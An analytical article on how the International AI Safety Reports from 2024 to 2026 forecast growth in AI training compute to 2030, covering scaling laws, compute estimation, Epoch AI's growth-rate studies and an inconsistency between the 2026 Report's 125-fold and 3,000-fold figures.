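# Can AI Training Compute Keep Growing to 2030? The Analysis in the International AI Safety Reports

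## The reports and the vocabulary of compute scaling

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. A group of governments asked for it in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. It reviews what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Each edition also has a section on how AI may advance in the coming years, and much of that section concerns the amount of computation developers use to train a model. Developers have multiplied this amount year after year since the early 2010s, and many researchers credit the growth in computation and data with most of the recent progress in AI. How long developers can keep multiplying it directly affects what AI may be able to do by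 2030.

### Mandate, authors and dates

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where thirty nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI through an independent international report. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the government's web page for the International AI Safety Report (2025). The UK also provides the secretariat, based at its AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025).

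The first edition, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (2024), was an interim report with contributions from 75 experts. It came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report (2025), had 96 contributors. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second full edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, as the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report.

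Bengio's team issued two short supplements, called Key Updates, between the two full editions. According to the announcement, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), they did so because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, and its *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

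Independent researchers led by Bengio write the text and have full discretion over it. Senior academics, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees comment on drafts. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a panel member for that edition. The United States, where companies develop most of the leading models, had a Department of Commerce official on the 2025 panel but does not appear in the 2026 Report's list of members.

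The reports synthesise existing research and do not recommend policy. Their forecasts are therefore usually other people's, and are only as reliable as the studies they come from. On computation, those studies most often come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. Epoch staff have also belonged to the reports' writing group, Tamay Besiroglu for the first two editions and Anson Ho for the two full editions. This means that people who know the data are in charge of describing it, but also that agreement between the reports and Epoch is weak evidence that Epoch is right.

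### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with chip speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. Developers reach large totals by running many chips for a long time. For example, Google trained its model PaLM on 6,144 chips for 50 days.

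For language models, two numbers give a good estimate of the total. One is the number of parameters, N, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, D, that the model processes in training; a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from how training works. The model reads some text and predicts the next token, and for each token it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. (Some recent models use only part of their parameters for each token. For those, N is the number in use.)

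Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, makes a convenient example. It has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Most of the multiples in the reports are relative to a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 34 times Chinchilla's. The largest training compute that any developer had made public by 2023 was 10²⁵ FLOP, for Inflection-2.

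The GPT-4 figure is less certain than its constant use suggests. In a note to a chart of Epoch's data, the Interim Report gives a likely error of a factor of five for recent undisclosed models, including GPT-4. On that basis, the true number could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. "10,000 times GPT-4" then means 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on the central estimate, with the same factor of five on either side. The error matters little when comparing multiples of the same model, but it does matter when comparing a multiple of GPT-4 with an absolute number of FLOP or with a multiple of another model's compute.

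### Scaling laws

Developers buy more compute because of scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that link compute, model size and data to a model's prediction error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the best-known early ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They varied model size, dataset size and compute, and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss fell as a power law in each of the three, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's exact width and depth had little effect on the loss.

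In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor cuts the error by a fixed percentage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few per cent. A developer who wants steady improvement therefore has to keep multiplying resources rather than add the same amount each year, which is why growth is expressed in factors per year throughout the discussion.

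A second result concerned how to divide a fixed compute budget C between model size N and training data D. With C fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that most of any extra compute should go into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Ten times the compute would then mean a model about 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times the data. Practice was similar for a while, as most large models before Chinchilla were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of size, according to *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026).

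Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways. They trained models of fixed size on different amounts of text. They fixed the compute and varied the size, looking for the size with the lowest loss. And they fitted a formula to the final loss L of the runs:

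L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added error from a model that is too small, and the third is the added error from too little data. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on about twice as many tokens.

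The square-root rule follows in a few steps. If compute is fixed, then N × D is fixed too, and every extra parameter costs some data. The best division is the point at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which works out as αA/N^α = βB/D^β. When α and β are about equal, this holds only at one particular ratio of tokens to parameters; call it k. Putting D = kN into C = 6ND gives C = 6kN², and therefore

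N = √(C/6k) and D = √(kC/6).

If the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed (it was 20 for Chinchilla), both grow with the square root of compute. A hundred times more compute then calls for ten times more data, and ten thousand times more compute calls for a hundred times more. With Kaplan's exponents, ten thousand times more compute would need only about twelve times the data. Estimates of when training text will run out therefore depend heavily on which scaling law they assume.

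DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

The ratio of 20 is less fixed than the square root. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind results, later work confirmed that tokens and parameters should grow roughly in proportion but found that better data lowers the best ratio. However, "compute-optimal" counts only the compute used in training. A smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, so a developer who expects many users has a reason to raise the ratio by training a smaller model on more text.

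### What the laws do not predict

Every edition warns against relying too heavily on these formulas. Some theorists have proposed explanations for them, but nobody has derived them from first principles, and they are not guaranteed to hold outside the range in which researchers tested them. The largest experiment possible within the limits of Hoffmann's study, with about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Chinchilla used about twelve times as much compute, and GPT-4 about four hundred times as much.

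The 2025 Report describes scaling laws as robust across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. It adds that nobody has scientifically established a breakdown, despite news reports at the time suggesting one. The 2026 Report goes a little further and takes the long record as a sign of something fundamental in how neural networks learn, though it still calls the laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

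Scaling laws also predict only a model's loss. Lower loss has gone along with higher scores on broad tests such as MMLU, but developers can't use it to predict when a particular skill will appear. For example, language models became able to add large numbers accurately only above a certain size, and only when users prompted them to work step by step.

Usefulness is even less directly tied to compute. The 2026 Report gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. One discontinued model is weak evidence, because a company may drop a model simply because a cheaper one has overtaken it. Something similar may have happened here, since GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, probably with less training compute. Still, the case shows that a model can improve as the scaling laws predict and not be worth keeping on the market.

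### Three questions about a trend

"Can compute keep growing?" can mean at least three things, each with different evidence. The first is whether the trend has held up to now, which can be checked by estimating the compute used to train past models and fitting a line. The second is whether the trend can physically continue, which depends on power stations, chip factories, the stock of data and the speed at which chips exchange information. The third is whether anyone will pay for it, and the evidence for that is about revenue and how long investors will wait for returns.

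Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The 2026 Report gives the speed of passenger aircraft as an example of progress that stalled. Speeds climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots. An analyst in 1960 would have seen a strong upward trend. Faster passenger flight was physically possible, and Concorde later carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound, but too few airlines could operate it profitably.

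The 2025 Report calls continued scaling "technically feasible" until about 2030, meaning physically possible, but leaves open in the same passage whether the economic returns would justify the expense. The 2026 Report likewise treats chip production as manageable "if investment is sustained", and names uncertainty about investment as a major reason why future capabilities are hard to foresee. Quoting the feasibility finding as a forecast of what companies will do leaves out the condition that investment continues.

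Growth in compute compounds, so if compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of gⁿ over n years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 27x | 243x | 2,187x |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 64x | 1,024x | 16,384x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 125x | 3,125x | 78,125x |

The 2026 Report states that growth of 5x a year would make training runs roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030. That figure is the middle entry of the last row, which gives the result of five years at that rate. Small differences in the yearly factor compound into large ones. After one year, growth at 5x gives a result 25% larger than growth at 4x, which is well inside the error of most estimates for a single model, but after seven years the result is nearly five times larger. The starting date matters as much, because moving it by one year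 at 5x changes the result by a factor of five. The 3,000 figure is relative to the largest models of about 2025, whereas the 2025 Report's multiples are relative to GPT-4, so the smaller number does not by itself mean a smaller training run.

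## What each edition said about scaling to 2030

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the International AI Safety Reports extended their compute forecast from the end of 2026 to 2030. The May 2024 edition described an open debate about whether developers could keep multiplying compute, while the February 2026 edition said this was physically possible. The numbers are harder to compare than the wording because the editions use different models as baselines, assume different growth rates and do not always make clear whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year.

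### The Interim Report: 40 to 100 times by the end of 2026

The Interim Report's compute forecast stops at the end of 2026. It projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would by then be trained with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models of 2023, using training methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. Multiplying the two ranges gives the equivalent of 120 to 2,000 times as much compute at 2023's efficiency.

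The forecast was based on compute growing 4x a year, which gives 64x over three years. The ends of the range correspond to 3.4x and 4.6x a year, so the forecast allowed for a fairly small error in the growth rate. The starting point is less clear. In the executive summary, the baseline is the most compute-intensive models of 2023, but in the chapter on capabilities it is those "currently published", which in May 2024 could have included newer ones. At 4x a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 in five months, so the difference in wording could matter almost as much as the width of the range.

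The Interim Report describes a debate among experts about whether the trend could continue and does not take a side. It lists possible shortages of text data, AI chips, money and local electricity, and adds that regulation could also affect the pace. It comes closest to giving a limit when it discusses funding, saying that large technology companies had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones, but that going further might be harder to pay for. At 4x a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years, so growth on trend would have reached the upper end of that range around 2029, beyond the period covered by the report's forecast.

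### The 2025 Report: 10,000 times by 2030

Eight months later, the 2025 Report kept the upper figure for the end of 2026, 100 times the compute of 2023's largest models, and dropped the lower one. It also added a forecast of 10,000 times that amount for 2030. The chapter treats the most compute-intensive models of 2023 and GPT-4 as the same baseline, using the former in its opening list of key information and the latter in the main text.

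The forecast of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute is a round number. If compute reaches 100 times GPT-4's at the end of 2026 and keeps growing at 4x a year, it will reach 6,400 times by the start of 2030 and 25,600 times by the end, so the forecast falls between the two.

The 2025 Report was able to look beyond 2026 mainly because of the Epoch 2030 study of August 2024, in which Epoch AI tried to estimate how large a training run the available power, chips, data and communication speeds would permit. The report called growth on this scale "likely feasible", but said that it depended on investment and policy decisions and was not guaranteed to continue. After the 2020s, it considered the current pace more likely to become infeasible than to continue, because of bottlenecks in data, chip production, financial capital and local energy supply.

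Confidence also varied by constraint. Electricity would likely not stop growth before the end of the decade, and chip production was unlikely to, provided investment continued. There was likely enough training data until 2030, but projections after that were highly uncertain. The constraint hardest to reconcile with the forecast was the difficulty of moving information between very large numbers of chips. According to some estimates in the 2025 Report, this would make training runs impossible at somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's compute. The trend would produce a run of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, so the forecast was already at the limit on the most pessimistic of those estimates.

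The 2025 Report also said it was unclear how this growth in compute would affect capabilities. It described a newer method, in which models write out longer chains of reasoning before answering, as another way to improve capabilities if larger training runs brought diminishing returns.

### The 2026 Report: feasible until around 2030

The 2026 Report raised the reported growth rate for the most compute-intensive models to 5x a year. Its main statement is that exponential growth in compute, algorithmic techniques and data is "technically feasible until around 2030". The 2025 Report had "until at least" instead of "until around", and its key information qualified the verdict with "likely". The 2026 Report drops that word from its main statement but keeps it in the technical supplement, which states that neither electricity nor chip production is expected to prevent further scaling this decade.

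The larger change concerns the years after 2030. The 2025 Report itself judged that the pace would probably become infeasible. The 2026 Report instead says that "some experts" expect data, chips, capital and energy to become harder to obtain on the scale needed, but that researchers may find ways to use them more efficiently or do without them. It describes the balance between these as highly uncertain. Both editions give about the same date for how long the pace can probably continue, so their statements about 2030 alone don't show this change.

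The new edition is also less consistent about what is known. Its main text says that compute per model can keep growing at current rates without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production. A few pages later, it lists among the evidence gaps whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace with AI development. The two statements are compatible if the first is a central estimate and the second warns that little evidence supports it, but the first sounds much more certain than that.

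The 2026 Report cites data centre investments totalling hundreds of billions of dollars as evidence that the earlier outlook had held up. Much of this investment had so far only been announced. The money also pays for more than larger training runs. According to the same edition, most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to research and development, and some goes to serving users. A company could build everything it has planned and still enlarge its biggest training run by much less than 5x a year.

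| Edition | Growth rate | Forecast for training compute | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | 4x a year | 40x to 100x by end of 2026 | Largest models of 2023 | Experts disagree on how long growth can last |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | 4x a year | 100x by end of 2026, 10,000x by 2030 | Largest models of 2023, or GPT-4 | Likely feasible to 2030; more likely infeasible afterwards |
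| 2026 Report, key information | Not given | 125x by 2030 | Not given | No hard limits in energy, chips or data |
| 2026 Report, main text | 5x a year | About 3,000x by 2030 | Models "today" | Technically feasible until around 2030 |
| 2026 Report, technical supplement | "Existing growth rates" | 10,000x by 2030 | GPT-4 | Chip production could support 100,000x |

### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

The last three rows all come from one section of one edition. The supplement gives 10,000 because the passage on chips repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, including a figure that fitted growth of 4x a year. The main text uses an updated rate of 5x a year, and at that rate seven years of growth from GPT-4 would give about 78,000 times its compute.

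The 125-fold figure is harder to explain. According to the key information, forecasts suggest that the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. About a page later, the main text gives a figure of roughly 3,000 times and cites two sources for it. The key information cites none, and the 125 does not appear again in the section's main text or its supplement. The executive summary's paragraph on progress through 2030 gives no multiple for compute.

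The 2026 Report does not explain its two figures, so any explanation has to come from arithmetic. Growth of 5x a year gives a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five. Five years from early 2026 ends in early 2031, reasonably close to the end of 2030. Three years ends in early 2029, which is hard to describe as "by 2030". Four years ends at the start of 2030 and gives a 625-fold increase, a figure that appears in neither passage.

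The 125-fold figure could also cover only the growth from 2027 to 2030, in which case it would imply the same amount of compute in 2030 as the 3,000-fold figure. Or it could be a forecast that growth will slow down. Spread over five years, a 125-fold increase is about 2.6x a year, roughly half the current rate. The phrase "forecasts suggest" would suit that reading, since it sounds like an outside projection. But according to the main text, growth at current rates is feasible until around 2030, and it would be odd to introduce that argument with a projection of half the rate and not mention the slowdown.

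The two figures may also answer different questions. The 125 figure comes with a claim that compute could grow that much without hitting hard limits, which does not make it a maximum, whereas the 3,000 figure only extends a trend. On this reading, developers could safely expect 125-fold growth, and the trend would take them further than anyone had checked. The wording allows this reading, but it would make the main text's verdict much stronger than the one in the key information, which is meant to summarise the main text.

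The most likely cause seems to be a miscounted number of years, though nothing in the text confirms this. The discrepancy matters a good deal in practice, because the figures differ by a factor of about 25 and many readers of a long government-backed report will read only the key information.

### The forecasts on one scale

The forecasts are easier to compare when all are converted to FLOP. For the first two editions, GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can stand for the largest models of 2023. The 2026 Report gives no figure for the models of "today", but according to a chart caption, the largest training runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. A reasonable assumption for the largest model of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25 times GPT-4's compute and equals two years of growth at 5x a year. On that assumption, the forecasts compare as follows.

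| Forecast | Starting compute (FLOP) | Result (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, end of 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ | 40 to 100 |
| 2025 Report, end of 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 100 |
| 2025 Report, 2030 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |
| 2026 Report, 125x by 2030 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁸ | about 3,100 |
| 2026 Report, 3,000x by 2030 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 75,000 |
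| 2026 Report, chip production limit in 2030 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 |

The Epoch 2030 study judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, the same size that the 2025 Report forecast. The 125-fold figure implies less than a third of that, and the 3,000-fold figure implies 7.5 times as much. The edition containing both figures could therefore be used to argue that the outlook for 2030 has become more modest since January 2025, or that it has become far more ambitious.

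The 2026 Report states that compute can keep growing at current rates, and one of the two works it cites for this is the Epoch 2030 study. In August 2024, when the study was published, the current rate was 4x a year. Seven years of growth at 4x from GPT-4 gives 3.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to the study's estimate of what is feasible. Seven years at 5x gives 1.6 × 10³⁰, which is well above it. The study's estimate for chips alone would allow a run of that size, but a training run also needs power, data and fast enough connections between its chips. The Report's other source may support the higher rate, but the Epoch study does not by itself show that growth of 5x a year can last until the end of 2030.

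The 7.5-fold gap looks smaller when measured in time. Growing from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a 400-fold increase, takes about 4.3 years at 4x a year and 3.7 years at 5x. If the starting model dates from mid-2025, the faster trend would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 rather than late 2029. It might run into difficulty even sooner, because the study's figure is for 2030, and fewer chips and power stations will exist a year or two before then. "Feasible until around 2030" may therefore be off by a year or so at the higher growth rate.

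All of this depends on the assumed starting point, as a few alternatives show.

| Starting compute (FLOP) | After 125x | After 3,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 10²⁶ (the floor in the 2026 chart caption) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (assumed for 2025) | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |

Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the 3,000-fold forecast is 1.5 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the Epoch study judged likely, which is well within the error of such estimates. The forecast would fall below the Epoch figure only if the starting model used less than about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is improbable given the chart caption. The 125-fold forecast would need a starting model of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to reach the Epoch figure, about three times what was assumed for 2025. Changing the starting model can therefore bring each forecast closer to the Epoch estimate, but it cannot bring the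 two forecasts closer to each other.

### What the OECD scenarios assume

The 2026 Report presents its conclusion on feasibility alongside four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental economic research body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The OECD worked with Bengio's team to include the scenarios and published the full analysis in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026). The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, ranging from little change since 2025 to performance at or above human level on cognitive tasks. Each has a "pathway" that explains how the world could get there, including the role of compute and investment.

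In the OECD's scenario where progress stalls, existing methods hit fundamental limits after 2025. Developers may have trouble obtaining compute or other inputs, or investment may drop significantly. Progress could also stall because larger training runs and stronger reasoning systems bring diminishing returns, or because nobody finds a major new algorithm. In those last two cases, compute could keep growing for some time while capabilities barely improved.

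The scenario of slower progress depends more directly on scaling slowing down. In it, investors see lower returns and become less willing to pay for further growth, while shortages of hardware, infrastructure, natural resources, data and energy make rapid expansion difficult. Larger training runs still help, but less than in recent years. By 2030, AI systems are useful assistants that can carry out computer tasks for a user but cannot robustly learn new skills. The OECD compares this slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had found the easier ones.

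The finding that continued scaling is feasible applies more or less as written only in the scenario where progress continues. In that scenario, compute and data keep growing without substantial limits before 2030, and developers also overcome some current weaknesses, such as the inability to keep learning after training. AI systems could then complete many digital tasks that take a professional a month. The historical comparison is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades.

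For progress to accelerate, scaling has to continue or speed up alongside algorithmic breakthroughs and growing contributions from AI to its own development. The OECD does not say how much faster compute would grow. Growth of 5x a year already leads beyond 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, so faster growth would go even further past what the Epoch study considered likely. An acceleration that came mainly from better algorithms would not require this faster growth in compute.

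The 2026 Report cites the Epoch study in support of two of these pathways, one in which shortages slow progress and one in which progress continues because there is room to grow. The study can support both because its estimates for each constraint span a wide range, and the lower end fits the slower pathway. The evidence for the verdict is therefore also evidence for a scenario in which the verdict is too optimistic.

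None of the four scenarios includes a compute figure or a probability. The OECD analysis treats them all as plausible, and the key information reports little expert consensus on which is most likely. The scenarios therefore commit to much less than the sentence on technical feasibility does. They allow that compute growth could stop for lack of investment or slow because of physical shortages, and that progress could stall even if compute keeps growing.

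The executive summary gives bottlenecks in data or energy as an example of what might slow progress before 2030, but the technical supplement argues that energy will probably not be a bottleneck until at least the end of the decade. The supplement is more specific and includes estimates, so it is probably the better guide to the report's position on electricity.

### Did the Key Updates change the judgement?

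Neither of the two Key Updates seems to have revised the forecast. The highlights and introduction of the First Key Update (October 2025) give no compute forecast for 2030, but the update did change the explanation of recent progress. It attributed the year's gains mainly to training models to reason step by step and to using more compute when a model answers, rather than simply to training larger models.

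The update also says that pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, remains important, citing as evidence that the four models with the largest training runs all came out in 2025. This shows that developers were still enlarging their runs, but it is weak evidence that they were keeping up the earlier pace, since a year of growth at 1.5x could also produce several record-breaking models.

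The shift towards reasoning affects how much a policymaker can learn from a compute forecast. If a growing share of improvement comes from compute that companies use after a model's release, training compute could grow more slowly than 5x a year without capabilities slowing as much. The 2026 Report repeated this point in its list of key developments and added that more compute for initial training also continues to improve models.

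The Second Key Update, on safeguards, does not discuss the growth of training compute in its highlights or introduction. It comes closest in a remark on removing harmful material from training data, where it describes the broad link between dataset size and performance as well established but says it is still uncertain how particular features of the data lead to particular abilities.

The February 2026 assessment, with its two different multiples, appears to be the series' most recent position on scaling. An Australian government page on the International AI Safety Report, last updated on 1 June 2026, still describes the October text as the first of two Key Updates since January 2025, and both came before the 2026 Report.

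## How fast training compute has grown

The first two reports base their forecasts on training compute growing 4x a year, and the third uses 5x. Researchers obtained these rates by estimating the training compute of many models and fitting a line to the results. Many developers do not publish how much compute they used, especially for their largest models, so the accuracy of the rates depends on how accurate outsiders' estimates are.

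### Estimating compute from outside

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, describe two methods. If a model's size and the amount of its training data are public, an analyst can count the operations, which for a language model usually means using the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. If only the hardware and the training time are public, the analyst can use

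C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the largest number of FLOP per second that a chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

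Epoch's own worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation, the total is

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

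Epoch had to assume both the number format and the utilisation. At 50% utilisation the answer would be about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The inputs are much less certain for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The chip estimate is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With 70,000 chips, 125 days and 30% utilisation, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times GPT-4's compute. The low ends of both ranges give 0.9 × 10²⁶ and the high ends 4.2 × 10²⁶, so the result could be off by about a factor of two even if the utilisation is right.

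When a developer discloses neither the training compute nor the hardware, analysts sometimes estimate compute from the cost of training. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI infers from this that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is based mostly on comparisons with other models, and Epoch labels it speculative.

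The 2025 Report puts the likely error of such estimates at a factor of two, and keeps the Interim Report's factor of five for undisclosed models. Errors of this size distort a long trend less than a short one. If the estimate for the last model in a series is five times too high, the calculated growth rate will be about 12% too high over 14 years, but more than twice its true value over two years.

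### The two studies behind the rates

The 4x rate goes back to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which collected 123 milestone models published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a model had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as by having more than 1,000 citations. Models from 2020 onwards were too recent for these tests, so the researchers chose them by judgement. They counted only the compute used in the final training run, because papers often leave out earlier trial runs.

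Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, across 98 models, it doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. This is about 4.4x a year, which the 2025 Report rounds to a doubling every six months, or 4x a year. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the researchers fitted a line to the compute estimates and used its slope to calculate the growth rate. To obtain the interval, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two. They chose that range because their two estimation methods had differed by about as much when applied to the same papers.

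The 4.4x is an average over all milestone models, and compute for the largest ones seemed to grow more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues defined a large-scale model as one whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models published within two years of it. In their main fit, 16 models since late 2015 met this definition. Their compute doubled every 9.9 months (with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1), or about 2.3x a year. The researchers first picked these models by eye, then set a threshold to match, and they warned that the slower growth might be noise.

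Earlier studies disagreed far more. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI used data on 15 systems to estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than 11x a year. Alex Lyzhov later found a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017. With so few models, one or two unusually large ones could greatly change the estimated growth rate.

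In May 2024, Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 models from 2010 onwards, in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. They replaced the old threshold with a simpler one, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. They again fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute and used resampling to get the intervals.

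| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top ten language models, recent | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

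The choice of ten models makes little difference, since any cut-off from five to twenty gives a rate between about 5.2x and 5.4x for the whole period. Applying the old definition of a large model to the same new data has a larger effect, lowering the rate from 5.3x to 3.7x. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used very large amounts of compute to simulate games of Go, lowers the recent frontier rate from 4.2x to 3.3x.

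Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Sevilla and Roldán tentatively suggest that developers had until then used much smaller clusters than the available hardware allowed, so they could expand quickly. Runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Training compute for language models started below the frontier and grew faster until it caught up around 2020.

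As a check, Sevilla and Roldán extrapolated from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year would lead to 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5x to 3 × 10²⁵. Their estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two, but they had derived those growth rates from data that included GPT-4. Someone with only the data up to GPT-3 would have estimated yearly growth of 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, and would have predicted between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence for the method.

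### Why 5x replaced 4x

The 2026 Report does not explain why its rate is higher. The most likely reason is that the two editions measure different groups of models. The 2025 Report applies its 4x rate to flagship models but supports it with the average for machine learning models in general. The 2026 Report's 5x rate is for the most compute-intensive models and matches the rate Epoch AI now gives for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval of 4x to 6x).

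The change from 4x to 5x is not evidence that growth sped up between January 2025 and February 2026. Both rates were already in the 2024 study, which recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010.

If training compute grew 5x a year from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, it would end up about 3.4 times as large as if it grew 4x a year. Epoch's interval for the growth rate is wider than the difference between the editions. At its upper end, 6x a year, compute would end up about nine times as large as at 4x.

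### Grok 4 and the missing estimates for 2026

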